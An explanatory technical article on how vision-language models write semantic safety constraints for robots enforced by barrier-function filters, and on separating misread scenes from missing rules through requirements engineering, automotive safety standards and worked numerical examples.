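# Wrong perception and wrong rules in robot safety constraints written by vision-language models

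## How a vision-language model comes to set a robot's safety limits

A vision-language model is a machine-learning model that takes images and text and answers in text. Robotics researchers have begun using these models to write safety limits for robots. The model receives a camera image of the scene and lists the hazards in it and the rules that would prevent them. A separate program, the safety filter, then changes the robot's commands only as much as needed to keep the robot within those rules. The systems described below date from 2024 to 2026. Nearly all come from university laboratories, which tested them on robot arms handling household objects and on mobile robots moving through buildings.

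A limit of this kind is usually called a semantic safety constraint. It depends on what objects are and what they can do, as well as where they are. A rule against carrying water over a laptop is semantic, because whether the arm may pass through the empty air above the laptop depends on what the gripper holds. A geometric rule, such as one against bumping into the laptop, needs only the laptop's shape and position.

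A robot arm at a kitchen counter might have to bring a tea towel from the far end to a person working within reach. The shortest path runs close to a knife and, next to it, a frying pan that someone took off the stove a minute ago. The arm could drag the knife towards the person or trail the towel across the hot pan. The pan looks the same hot or cold in an ordinary colour image.

### From camera image to corrected command

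Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, built what they believe is the first system to combine this kind of common-sense reasoning with robot control with formal guarantees. The system is easy to follow because each stage is a separate component.

The process starts with a depth camera, which records a colour and a distance for each pixel. The team took roughly 50 to 200 images of each scene from different positions and merged them into a three-dimensional map. One model cut the images into segments. Another, CLIP, which scores how well a picture matches a phrase, compared each segment with a fixed list of object categories and gave it the best-matching name. In the kitchen, this stage should identify a knife, a pan and a person among the coloured points, and give the shape and position of each.

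The language model (GPT-4o in these experiments) then inferred the hazards. It received a short description of the scene, the name of the object in the gripper and the name of one other object, but not the map. Its answers had to fit a fixed format. It identified which of twelve spatial relations, such as "above", "under" and "around", were unsafe, and stated whether the arm should take extra care near the other object and whether the gripper could rotate freely. For a cup of water and a laptop, the answers were "above", "caution" and "constrained rotation". The researchers asked each question about a spatial relation several times and took the majority answer.

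A motor controller cannot use the word "above", so the next stage turned it into geometry. The software copied the laptop's points, moved the copy upwards beyond the arm's reach, and fitted a smooth closed surface around both sets, forming an invisible column that rose from the laptop. For the knife, "around" would give a shape more like a bubble. The safety filter then checked each command against all these shapes, 45 times a second, and sent the motors the closest command that avoided them. Commands could come from a person steering the arm or from a trained control policy. In one demonstration by Brunke and colleagues, on a table with 17 objects, the arm carried a dry sponge straight over the laptop but took a cup of water slowly around it.

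Later systems give the image itself to the model. Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026) did this for mobile robots in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*. Their vision-language model outputs short expressions that pair an object with one of four operators (on, near, around, between) and sorts them into safe and unsafe. A wet-floor sign in an office should yield "around the sign" as an unsafe region. A segmentation model finds the sign's pixels, the software widens that patch, and the depth readings place it on a floor grid with cells 20 cm wide. A cell counts as safe if at least half of the points observed in it were safe. The vision-language model that the team chose took about four seconds per answer, while the controller issued a command every tenth of a second, so the filter processes about forty commands using the same reading of the scene.

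*Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety* (Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the model the task along with the image, because the same scene can be harmless for one task and dangerous for another. The model first outputs whether the robot should refuse the task, such as putting a metal cup in the microwave. If not, it lists pairs of objects, the hazard between them and a relation to avoid. For example, a cup could spill on a laptop, so the robot should avoid moving the cup above it. The final stage steers the arm around the resulting region with a technique called obstacle modulation, whereas Brunke and Ravichandran use a barrier function.

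The format of the model's answer restricts which dangers can reach the filter. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) prompts its model for the single most critical obstacle in the robot's way. If a knife and a pan are both on the counter, one of them gets no limit, however good the model is. Sosa Guzmán and colleagues offer their model only spatial relations. They list as future work hazards that grow with the duration of exposure, as damage from heat often does.

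### The safe set and the barrier function

The safe set is the collection of robot states that the filter treats as allowed. A barrier function, usually written h, assigns a number to every state: zero or positive inside the safe set, negative outside it. For the knife, a natural choice is the gripper's distance from it minus a margin, here 0.3 m:

h = distance to the knife − 0.3 m

At 0.7 m from the knife, h is 0.4. At 0.3 m, the edge of the safe set, h is zero, and at 0.2 m it is −0.1.

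Keeping the arm safe then means keeping h from dropping below zero. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the idea to the mathematician Nagumo, who showed in the 1940s that a system stays inside such a set exactly when h is not decreasing at the edge. For an arm already in motion, a rule that bites only at the edge comes rather late. Some later methods went the other way and forbade any decrease of h anywhere, which is stricter than necessary, since the arm could then never come closer to the knife than it already was. The modern condition lies between the two:

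dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

The left side is the rate of change of h. The designer chooses α, a function that is zero at zero and rises as h rises. So h may fall quickly when the arm is far from the knife, slowly when it is near, and not at all at the edge of the safe region, where h is zero.

Ravichandran and colleagues used α(h) = 0.25h on their robots. With that setting, at 0.7 m from the knife, h is 0.4 and α(h) is 0.1, so h may fall by no more than 0.1 per second. Because h is the distance minus a constant, the arm may approach the knife at no more than 0.1 m/s. The cap is 0.05 m/s at 0.5 m and zero at 0.3 m. An arm that always moved at the cap would close about 22% of the remaining gap to the 0.3 m line each second and never cross it.

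The condition also applies when the arm starts closer to the knife than the limit allows. At 0.2 m from the knife, α(h) is −0.025, so the arm must retreat at 0.025 m/s or more. Ames and colleagues consider this useful in practice, because noise and modelling errors can push a real machine slightly past the limit.

Suppose the arm is 0.7 m away and its planner commands 0.3 m/s towards the knife and 0.2 m/s sideways. The filter chooses the velocity closest to that command that satisfies the inequality. If the gripper behaves like a point that moves exactly as commanded, the filter reduces the speed towards the knife to 0.1 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. If the planner had commanded an approach at 0.05 m/s, the filter would not have changed the command. Each additional limit adds one inequality to the same problem, which the program solves again at each step.

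The language model's words are used to set h and α. The object and the relation determine h. In Brunke and colleagues' system, the word "caution" reduces α, so the arm approaches the boundary more slowly. In the knife example, halving α would halve the permitted approach speed at 0.7 m, to 0.05 m/s.

### Why researchers turned to language models

Before language models were used for this, an engineer wrote h by hand, mostly to describe collisions. Singletary, Guffey and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-Critical Manipulation for Collision-Free Food Preparation*, put a barrier-function filter on Flippy2, a robot arm from Miso Robotics that deep-fries food. In a working kitchen, baskets shift and workers push the equipment, so a path that was clear an hour ago may now hit something. The filter adjusts the stored path instead of planning a new one each time. In their simplest example, h is the distance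 between the centers of two spheres minus their radii, and α is proportional to h, as in the knife case. They also proved that limiting the commanded velocities keeps the real, heavy arm safe, provided that the arm starts with enough clearance for its initial speed error and that its low-level controllers correct such errors fast enough.

The function h depends only on shape and position, so a vat of hot oil and an empty box of the same size would get the same limit.

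One collision formula works for every solid object, so it is not hard to write by hand. Semantic limits have no such formula, and Brunke and colleagues call them "tedious to specify manually". Whether the space above an object is off limits, for example, depends on what the arm is carrying, so each pair of a carried object and a nearby one has to be considered separately. Twenty objects make 380 such pairs. With twelve spatial relations for each pair, that is 4,560 separate judgements, not counting any about speed or tilt.

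There are stronger reasons for this approach than saving labour. Ravichandran and colleagues argue that a designer cannot supply the rules in advance, because a robot in an office or a home will meet situations that nobody foresaw. Sosa Guzmán and colleagues make the same point about any predefined set of hazards. In *From Words to Safety*, Feng, Zhang and Bansal (2025) observe that such limits are hard to anticipate and encode but easy to state in ordinary language, and their navigation system takes them from the user as free-form instructions. Changing what counts as a failure also typically means redesigning or retraining the safety filter, according to *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026).

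Language models seemed to offer a way around these problems, since their training text contains a lot about what spills, burns, cuts and breaks. Lee, Guo and Kavraki (2026), in *Foundation-Model-Guided Topology-Aware Semantic Risk Fields for Manipulation*, open with a premise the whole field shares: "Collision-free motion can still be semantically unsafe." Their model rates how risky it is to hold one object on each of six sides of another. The software then spreads that risk through the free space around the object, so a shelf between the water and the laptop lowers the risk. In one of their simulated scenes, a robot carries a banana near a hot stove. The planner weighs the risk as a cost against other costs instead of treating it as a limit, so it can still choose a risky path if the alternatives have high enough costs.

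Companies are interested too. A Romanian news report, Știrile ProTV's *Google își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială să nu rănească bebelușii*, quotes Google DeepMind's head of robotics, Carolina Parada, as claiming that a robot running Gemini Robotics 2.5 can identify hazards as it works and change its path to avoid them. Her claim describes the robot's behavior, not a model writing limits for a separate filter.

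The main argument for using language models is that they can produce a rule for a situation no engineer listed, but that rule may be wrong. A hand-written list is easier to check, because an engineer can read all of it before switching the robot on. A model that writes rules on the spot does so when the robot is already in the situation, so an engineer can't review them beforehand.

### The unseen knife and the pan without a rule

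Suppose the segmentation step merges the knife with the steel tray under it. The model never receives the label "knife", no region forms around the blade, and the filter's problem contains no inequality for it. The model might have written a good rule about knives if it had received the label. This is a perception error because the system missed something its sensors could show.

Or suppose the model correctly labels the knife, the pan and the person, but writes a limit only for the knife. A general collision limit may still keep the arm itself off the pan, but a few centimetres of clearance will not stop a hanging towel from trailing across it. This is a specification error. Better pan detection would not have helped, because the system read the scene correctly but the rules left out a real hazard.

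The filter enforces whatever constraints it is given. It finds the nearest command that satisfies its inequalities, so a hazard without an inequality has no influence on the result. Hu and colleagues' theorem guarantees that the gripper will not hit the obstacle only "assuming accurate safety assessment" and accurate geometry. A correct limit on the knife can make a missing limit on the pan matter more. If the arm starts 0.2 m from the knife with the pan behind it, the filter makes the arm back away from the knife and towards the pan. As it does, h rises, and the filter's log shows the condition satisfied at every step.

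## Telling a misread scene from a missing rule

The overlooked knife and the missing pan rule need different fixes. Software engineers drew the underlying distinction for ordinary programs in the 1990s, and most of it also applies to robots.

### What a rule has to guarantee

Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, separates the machine from its environment. A requirement is a condition on the environment, such as "nobody gets cut or burned, and the towel doesn't scorch". A specification is narrower and tells a programmer enough to build the machine without knowing anything more about the environment. "Keep the gripper 0.3 m from the knife" is meant to do this. In her description of *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering*, which she and Jackson published the same year, Zave writes that for requirements the environment "is the only thing".

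Facts about the environment connect the two. If D stands for those facts, S for the specification and R for the requirement, the engineer has to show that

D, S ⊢ R

which means that D and S together imply R. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, teach this to software students as the Zave–Jackson validation formula. In the kitchen, D includes the facts that blades cut, that a frying pan stays hot for a while after it leaves the stove, and that a towel hangs well below the gripper holding it. S is the knife rule. From D and S the engineer can derive that the arm won't drag the knife into anyone. She can derive nothing about burns, because S leaves out the pan.

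Whether a misread scene violates S depends on how S is worded. Under Jackson's strict definition, a programmer can use only what reaches the machine, so the rule should be to stay 0.3 m from any region that the segmentation model labels "knife". D must then also include the condition that every knife gets this label. When the software merges the knife with the steel tray under it, the robot obeys S, but D is false. If S is about real knives, the same event violates S. The limits that vision-language models write are about knives and pans, not labels. This wording is also more useful for finding faults because it separates misreadings from missing rules.

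A formal check can't fill the gap in S. For automated vehicles, *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) concludes that engineers can formally verify a behaviour specification only for consistency, because its validity depends on how complete their catalogue of the operating environment is. A checker could find two contradictory knife rules, but it could not find the missing pan rule if the catalogue omits the fact that pans get hot.

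### The car industry's vocabulary

Carmakers met the same problem with automated driving. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), the international standard usually called ISO 21448, deals with vehicles that behave dangerously although nothing in them is broken. ISO gives two kinds of cause:

- An **insufficiency of specification** is a specification, possibly incomplete, that contributes to hazardous behaviour. One example is an uncommon road sign that nobody put in the specification, so the vehicle cannot handle it.
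- A **performance insufficiency** is a limit on technical capability that contributes to hazardous behaviour, such as the limited range of a sensor.

Both definitions also cover a failure to deal with foreseeable misuse. Either kind can have no effect until a triggering condition, some specific feature of the situation, activates it. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) reduces the two kinds to incomplete requirements and technical limitations. The standard applies only to road vehicles, and it leaves out heat hazards unless the intended functionality directly causes them, so robot builders can use its vocabulary but can't claim that it covers their robots.

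ISO's "insufficiency of specification" and "performance insufficiency" match specification error and perception error closely but not exactly, because ISO's "specification" includes the requirements engineers set for the sensors. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, count a detector whose chosen range is too short for its roads as an insufficiency of specification, and a detector that misses too many obstacles as a performance insufficiency. Brunke and colleagues' robot arm names objects from a fixed list of categories. If "frying pan" were missing from that list, the pan would get the wrong name. This would be an insufficiency of specification in ISO's terms, but still a perception error for the robot, since the colour image clearly showed a pan.

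The boundary between a specification error and a component failure also blurs when a model writes the rules. Koopman and Widen point out that ISO 21448 assumes developers can write a complete enough specification before deployment, but in the kitchen, the model writes the limits after the robot has arrived. A missing pan limit is a gap in the specification the filter uses, and it is also a failure of the model, a component the engineer told to list every hazard. The term "specification error" refers to errors in the limits themselves, whoever or whatever wrote them.

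Engineers who test automated vehicles sometimes draw this as three overlapping circles: the behaviour people intend, the behaviour the specification describes, and the behaviour of the finished machine. Ideally the three coincide. Trailing a towel across the pan falls inside the specified and implemented circles but outside the intended one. Dragging the overlooked knife falls inside the implemented circle alone. ISO defines intended functionality as specified functionality, so its terms don't distinguish the first two circles.

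The circles also depend on where the robot works. *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts* (2019) ties every judgement of validity to a purpose, a context and a realisation (the system actually built). A rule that covers only knives might be entirely valid at a sandwich counter with no stove.

### One hundred cells of counter

The circles become countable if they contain robot states. Three sets are enough:

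- **T**: the states that are truly safe.
- **C**: the states that the rule would allow if the system read the scene perfectly.
- **P**: the states that the filter allows, which is its safe set.

A state is dangerous but allowed if it is in P but not in T. If it is also in C, a perfect reading would have allowed it too, so the error is in the specification. If it is not in C, a perfect reading would have blocked it, so the error is in perception or grounding. Comparing the sets does not separate perception errors from grounding errors, because a misjudged distance and a knife rule attached to the wrong object both make P differ from C.

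A ten-by-ten grid divides the counter into 100 cells, each either safe or dangerous for the gripper to be above while it holds the towel. The dangerous cells are a block near the knife, two cells wide and three deep, and a three-by-three block near the pan. The model writes a limit for the knife only. With perfect perception, this limit would block exactly the six knife cells. But the depth camera places everything one cell too far back, so the filter blocks four of the knife cells and two harmless cells behind them.

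| Cells | Number | In T | In C | In P | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the knife, blocked | 4 | no | no | no | Correct |
| Near the knife, allowed | 2 | no | no | yes | Perception or grounding error |
| Near the pan, allowed | 9 | no | yes | yes | Specification error |
| Harmless, blocked | 2 | yes | yes | no | Needless block |
| Harmless, allowed | 83 | yes | yes | yes | Correct |

Eleven dangerous cells are still allowed, two because of perception errors and nine because of specification errors. C and P both contain 94 cells, so comparing their sizes would not show any difference between them.

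Suppose a test scores the filter by counting how often the arm leaves P. The count will be zero even if the arm spends the whole test above the eleven dangerous cells. Counting exits from C would detect the danger at the two knife cells, but only a measure based on T, such as the number of scorched towels, would detect the danger from the pan.

When a system's model writes rules for whatever it detects, "the rule" in the definition of C must mean the rule the model would write if the scene were read correctly. Otherwise, the case in which the software merged the knife with its tray would count as a specification error, because the model wrote no knife rule and even a perfect reading would have none to apply.

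Many misreadings put no cell in danger. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that mistakes an unfamiliar sign ordering drivers to stop for a different sign with the same order, so the car still stops. Similarly, a robot that mistakes the frying pan for a saucepan will probably get the same limit. Duration also matters, and a single snapshot of cells doesn't capture it. Czarnecki and Kuwajima note that a detector can miss an obstacle for one frame without consequence, but missing it in every frame all the way to the obstacle can cause a crash. Attribution therefore has to start from the dangerous states and work back, since a list of the system's mistakes would include many that caused no danger.

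### Supplying the true scene or the true rule

Nobody can list T, C and P for a working kitchen, but an engineer can find the same division by replacing one part of the system with a correct version, repeating the run, and checking whether the failure disappears.

She supplies the true scene by replacing the output of the cameras and the segmentation model with a correct account of which objects are present and where they are, leaving the rule-writing model and the filter unchanged. If the arm now keeps clear of the hazard, the fault was in perception or grounding. She supplies the true rule by replacing the limits the model wrote with correct ones, leaving perception unchanged. If that fixes the failure, the fault was in the specification.

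Conrad and Schildbach (2024), in *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF*, analysed a trajectory planner for motorway driving, assuming that its map is always fully accurate and that it receives a complete list of moving objects every 50 milliseconds. Any hazards that remain under those assumptions can't come from a missed car or a wrong map.

These tests are easy to spoil. A scene description that includes the words "dangerously hot pan" already supplies half of the rule. A true rule given as a finished region in space includes the pan's correct position, so it corrects perception too. The rule should be given in words, so that the system has to find the pan itself. Language models also vary in their answers, so a single successful rerun may be luck. Brunke and colleagues took a majority vote for this reason.

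The supplied scene also has to stay accurate throughout the run. In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave one simulated filter the exact position of an obstacle at the start of each run and never updated it. In one group of tasks with moving obstacles, the robot collided in 90.5% of runs with this filter and 90.0% with no filter. A filter that tracked the objects at every step reduced this to 30.5%. An experimenter who supplied only the opening scene would have seen the collisions continue and might have blamed the rules.

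The two tests aren't equally easy to set up. ISO notes that a complete and objective scene exists only in simulation, because real sensors always deliver an incomplete and uncertain version of it. An experimenter in a laboratory can still measure where the knife is, but there is nothing comparable to measure for the true rule. Czarnecki and Kuwajima make this point about driving, where planning, unlike perception, has no ground truth, so engineers can judge a plan only by its quality or by how far it departs from a desired policy. Someone has to decide how close a towel may come to a hot pan, and an experimenter who has overlooked a hazard will also leave it out of the "true" rule.

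### When both are wrong

The camera's one-cell shift affects the pan too, although nobody notices while there is no pan rule. Supply the true rule and leave the depth error in place. The filter now blocks a three-by-three area for the pan, one row too far back, which covers six of the nine dangerous cells. Three pan cells and two knife cells remain open. The totals are:

- nothing supplied: 11 dangerous cells allowed
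- true scene only: 9
- true rule only: 5
- both: 0

The number of cells attributed to the camera depends on the order of repair. Repairing perception first cuts the count from eleven cells to nine, so perception accounts for two. If the rule is repaired first, perception accounts for five. Similarly, the rule accounts for six cells if it is repaired first and nine if it is repaired second. The difference comes from the three pan cells that either error would leave open on its own. The sets assign these cells to specification because a perfect reading would still have allowed them, but that is a convention about which question to ask first. An honest attribution reports the counts for both orders. If the failure persists with both the true scene and the true rule in place, the fault is elsewhere, perhaps in the motors or the filter's code.

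In other cases, correcting either the perception or the rule would have been enough. Suppose the blade is dangerous within 0.25 m, the limit is 0.3 m, and the camera's estimate is wrong by 0.1 m. The arm can then stop at an estimated 0.3 m when it is actually 0.2 m from the blade. Either a correct position or a limit of 0.4 m would prevent this. ISO calls such a weakness a multiple-point functional insufficiency, meaning one that leads to hazardous behaviour only together with weaknesses in other elements. By the definition of C, it is a perception error, since the rule would have been sound with a perfect reading. But an engineer could fairly object that the rule should have allowed for the camera's error.

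### Heat that an ordinary camera cannot show

A pan's temperature is an unsensed property. It fits neither category well, because perception errors cover only what the sensors could show. Czarnecki and Kuwajima give a similar example, road friction, which affects whether late braking ends in a crash but does not affect the camera's input.

Supplying the true scene gives a misleading result when the failure depends on a property the robot's sensors cannot detect. If the description includes "180 °C", the model may write a good limit and the failure will disappear, which suggests a perception error. But no improvement in reading the image would have produced that number. The experimenter can avoid this mistake by first supplying only what the sensors could have revealed, then supplying everything. If the failure disappears only at the second step, the cause is an unsensed property.

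Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, measured how much a camera reveals about heat. Their robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72 °C. The safety filter relied on a world model, a neural network that predicts what will happen next from images and the robot's actions. With a colour camera alone, the filter failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials. With an infrared camera added, it lifted the pan every time.

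They also propose a check that needs no robot run. Let Y be the label "safe" or "unsafe" and X the image. The mutual information

I(Y;X) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

is the uncertainty about the label, H(Y), minus the uncertainty that remains once the image is known. Divided by H(Y), it gives the share of the uncertainty that the image removes. Kim and colleagues estimated this share at 0.22 for colour images and 0.80 for infrared. Plain accuracy would have hidden most of the gap: a simple classifier working from the colour images was right 87% of the time, largely because most moments in the data were safe. An engineer could run this check on photographs of hot and cold pans before anyone writes a rule. The estimate is a lower bound, so a low score may also mean that the network extracted too little from the image.

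Adding sensors can help if they measure the relevant quantity. In *Safe-Night VLA* (2026), one task required a robot to ignore the reflection of its target in a mirror. Without a safety filter, the version with colour images succeeded in 2 of 20 trials, the version with colour and depth in 3, and the version with colour and thermal images in 12. The full system also had thermal images but succeeded in only 4, so having the relevant sensor does not guarantee good performance.

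A rule can also make up for a missing sensor. A robot that can't sense heat can still follow "Treat every pan as hot", so if the model could have written that rule and didn't, the towel scorches because of a specification error. "Avoid hot pans" is the worse rule for this robot, and by Jackson's definition isn't a usable specification, because it depends on a temperature the robot can't sense.

The cautious rule makes a robot treat every pan as hot, so it will make many detours around cold ones. Kim and colleagues measured the effect of such caution in a second experiment, with an opaque bottle that might or might not contain rice. The camera could show a spill once it happened but not whether the bottle was full. They tuned two filters to the same target for missed spills, and both allowed 14% of pours from a full bottle. When the bottle was empty and pouring was harmless, the filter with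 a touch sensor allowed 60% of pours and the camera-only filter allowed 18%.

### Filters that contain no written rule

All of this assumes that there is a rule to inspect. Some filters learn what to avoid from examples, which makes it less clear what C could be. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) argues that, in learned perception, rules can only partly specify categories such as pedestrians. A training set can't replace the specification, because it is incomplete and may not be representative. Salay and Czarnecki estimate that the lack of a specification rules out about half of the verification and testing methods that the older car-safety standard ISO 26262 recommends. The objection is that if nobody can state the rule, failures can't be sorted into misread scenes and missing rules.

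Some filters have a rule even though they appear not to. Park and colleagues' filter uses the internals of the robot's control network to identify which object the robot is reaching for, and it treats everything else as an obstacle. It never queries a language model about hazards, but it still follows a rule the researchers chose, "avoid everything except the target." They also chose to apply the rule only to the gripper, so it does not cover a trailing towel.

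The wax filter is a harder case because its code contains no rule to lift the pan at a given temperature. But Kim and colleagues defined failure through labels, marking a moment unsafe whenever the wax's average brightness in the infrared image passed a threshold that corresponds to 72 °C. Those labels serve as the rule, and C becomes the set of states that a filter would allow if it had learned them perfectly. The labels cover only overheated wax. Even with the pan's exact temperature, a filter trained on them could let the arm press the hot pan against someone's hand. Adding sensors would not fix this specification error, but new labels and retraining might.

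Interventions can separate causes in the wax experiment too. Besides the colour-only filter and the one with infrared, Kim and colleagues built a third that received only colour images in use, but whose world model had to reconstruct the infrared images during training. Its images contained no more information about heat than the colour-only filter's, with an information share of 0.15. It still lifted the pan in all 20 trials, though earlier than the filter with infrared and at much more scattered temperatures. The researchers conclude that learning how to intervene is different from detecting how close the danger is. The extra training apparently taught the filter to lift the pan without improving its estimate of the temperature. A missing rule can't explain the difference in behaviour, because the definition of failure stayed the same throughout.

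I find this a good reply to the objection, though a weaker test than swapping a rule in a system with separate parts.

 

Each change to a learned filter requires training another network, so any comparison is between whole networks rather than two versions of one part. Kim and colleagues could not tell whether the third filter did better because it represented the scene better or because it better predicted the effects of actions.

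## What the mathematical guarantees assume about the rules

The proof that a barrier function keeps a robot inside the safe set takes that set as given. *When World Models Lie* (2026), which studies filters that rely on learned predictions, notes that such proofs typically assume a known model of the robot's motion and a "well-specified failure set", meaning a correct list of the states to avoid. Later proofs drop the assumption that the robot knows exactly where everything is, but they don't prove that the list is correct.

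### A margin for measurement error

The filter computes h from an estimated distance, so a camera error of 0.1 m can bring the arm 0.1 m too close to the knife. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, worked out how much stricter the condition must be to cover such errors. They assume that the designer knows a bound ε, so that the estimate is never wrong by more than ε. The filter must then satisfy

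dh/dt − ε(a + b‖u‖) ≥ −α(h)

The filter calculates h and dh/dt from the estimate. The command is u, and ‖u‖ is its size. The constants a and b bound how fast the condition's terms can change with the robot's state. The subtracted amount is the most that an error in the estimate could add to the condition's value, which could make an unsafe command look acceptable. When ε is zero, this is the ordinary condition.

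For an arm moving straight at the knife, with α(h) = 0.25h as before, a is 0.25 and b is zero. An error bound of 0.1 m turns the condition into dh/dt ≥ −0.25(h − 0.1). At an estimated 0.7 m, the arm may approach at up to 0.075 m/s instead of 0.1 m/s, and it stops at an estimated 0.4 m. If the camera is wrong by the full 0.1 m, the blade is still 0.3 m away. If the arm can also move sideways, b is no longer zero, because an error in the knife's position also makes the filter miscalculate which direction leads away from the knife, and this matters more the faster the arm moves.

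In *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2021), Cosner, Singletary and colleagues tested the idea on a Segway driven at 1 m/s towards a wall of boxes. The Segway had to stay within 2 m of its starting point, so h = 2 − x, where x is its position. In simulation, the researchers set the estimated position 0.4 m behind the true one. With an ordinary filter, the Segway crossed the 2 m line after three seconds, although its estimated position never did. The real Segway, which estimated its position with a stereo camera, also crossed the line under the ordinary filter. The team then used motion-capture measurements to choose an error bound of 0.4 m, and the robust filter kept both the estimated and the true position behind the line.

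The margin can be large. In *Radar-Native Control Barrier Functions*, Mootz, Mojtahedi and Akhavian (2026) put a radar on a four-legged robot and set a minimum distance of 0.50 m. They added a margin of 0.258 m, calculated from bounds on the errors in distance, closing speed, bearing and the robot's own speed, and so predicted that the robot would stop at 0.758 m. Over ten trials it stopped at 0.777 m on average. They also simulated 508 encounters in which the robot could have backed away in time. It came too close in all 508 without the margin and in two with it.

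In Dean and colleagues' model of a system that learns to estimate positions from images, the error bound shrinks as the number of training images taken near the current state grows, so an engineer can calculate where to collect more. Their simulated Segway learned from 800 images. In the run with the robust filter, the largest error was 0.201, just over the assumed bound of 0.2, but the Segway still stayed in its safe set.

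### Why the knife's margin leaves the pan open

These theorems guarantee that the true state stays in the set where h ≥ 0. In the 100-cell counter, the margin shrinks P, the set the filter allows, until it fits inside C, the set the rule allows, but the proof doesn't involve T, the truly safe set.

Suppose the filter adds one cell on every side of the knife's block. It now blocks 20 cells, including all six dangerous ones, even though the camera still places everything one cell too far back. It also blocks 14 harmless cells, up from two. The pan's nine cells stay open if they lie outside this margin. A wide enough margin would reach the pan, since it lies beside the knife, but that protection would disappear if someone put the knife in a drawer.

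The radar filter has a similar gap. Each detected object caps the robot's forward speed, and with no detections, the filter leaves the planned speed unchanged. Mootz and colleagues state that their margin does not cover missed detections. When they lowered the radar's detection probability to 60% in simulation, the robot came too close in seven of the 508 encounters instead of two. A pan without a rule has the same effect as an object the radar misses in every frame, because the filter places no limit on the robot for either.

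Dean and colleagues also assume that each measurement corresponds to exactly one state, so that a perfect reading of the image would recover the state. A pan's temperature breaks this assumption because a colour image can't reveal it. If a designer added temperature to the state anyway, the error bound would have to cover everything from room temperature to the heat of the stove, and a robust filter would in effect treat every pan as hot. But the filter would need a barrier function that includes temperature, and someone would have to write the pan rule to get one.

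Later methods relax the assumptions about ε. *ATOM-CBF* (2025), which handles measurements unlike the training data, describes the original method as covering only "static, bounded perception errors". *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2025) constructs a safe controller without knowing how large the error is. Both methods address errors in the estimated state, whereas the missing pan rule is an error in h.

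### How CORE's theorem counts looks

A vision-language model can overlook a hazard entirely, which no bound on distance covers. The mobile-robot system of Ravichandran and colleagues, called CORE, comes with a theorem that allows for this. It counts looks, where one look is one answer from the model about one image. Four quantities matter:

- m(r) is a lower bound on the probability that one look detects an unsafe region r metres away.
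- k is the number of looks.
- δ is the total permitted probability that the robot ever enters an unsafe region.
- γ is the share of contexts in which m(r) may be wrong, for example because the model detects hazards there less often than m(r) assumes.

The proof tracks the nearest undetected hazard. Its distance r is unknown, so the proof uses the expected value of an index, c/(r + ℓ), which rises as the hazard gets closer. With the team's values, c = 1 and ℓ = 0.1, the index is about 0.24 at 4 m and 10 at the edge of the unsafe region.

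A look that finds no hazard is some evidence that none is close. The probability that k independent looks all miss a hazard at distance r is at most (1 − m(r))^k. The proof assumes that detection gets harder with distance, so a hazard that several looks have missed is more likely to be far away. The appendix shows that the expected index therefore falls with each additional look when the robot is standing still.

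The robot has to take enough looks to keep the expected index at or below c(δ − γ)/ℓ. If δ is 0.1 and γ is a third of that, the limit is 0.67, one fifteenth of the value at the edge of the unsafe region. By Ville's inequality, if a non-negative random quantity is never expected to rise, the chance that it ever reaches N times its starting value is at most 1/N. The chance of entering an undetected unsafe region at any point in the journey is therefore at most one in fifteen, or 6.7%. The last step of the proof assumes that the robot fails in all of the 3.3% of contexts where m(r) may be wrong, which raises the bound to 10%.

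The theorem also requires the robot to start with a clear area around it and the detection probability to be above zero within some maximum range. The team considers the range condition harmless because the designer can shorten the assumed range to the distance where detection drops to zero. But for a kind of hazard the model never names, detection is zero at every distance, so the range would shrink to zero. Further looks also leave the expected index unchanged, because (1 − 0)^k in the formula is 1 for any k. The theorem can cover such hazards only through γ.

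### What three looks can and cannot catch

Suppose each look detects a hazard with probability 85%, independently of the others. One look misses 15% of hazards, and all three looks miss 0.15³, or 0.34%. But if 5% of hazards are of a kind the model never lists, such as hot pans for a model that lists only blades, every look misses those. The share missed by all three looks is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0034, or about 5.3%.

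| Looks | Missed if the model can name every kind | Missed if it never names 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 19.3% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 0.34% | 5.3% |
| 10 | under 0.001% | 5.0% |

More looks can't bring the last column below 5%.

A test on single images can't show which column applies. A model that scores 85% might have an 85% chance of naming any hazard each time it looks, and would then miss 0.34% of hazards after three looks. Or it might always name the same 85% of hazards and never the other 15%, and would then miss 15% after three looks or thirty. An engineer could distinguish the two cases by photographing each hazard several times and counting those the model misses every time, but only for hazards she had thought of.

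Successive images from nearly the same position also tend to produce the same mistake, which Ravichandran and colleagues say is partly why they choose a cautious m(r). The majority vote in Brunke and colleagues' system likewise removes an occasional odd answer but not one that GPT-4o gives every time. Several models can also agree on a wrong prediction. In experiments in *When World Models Lie*, an ensemble's measured uncertainty could stay low while its predictions were systematically wrong.

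### Where the 85% comes from

CORE's detection rate comes from a test on 100 images sampled from the team's experimental setup. The chosen model, Gemma 3 27B, predicted unsafe regions correctly 85% of the time. The team based the detection rate on a statistical lower bound of 75% and had it decline slightly with distance.

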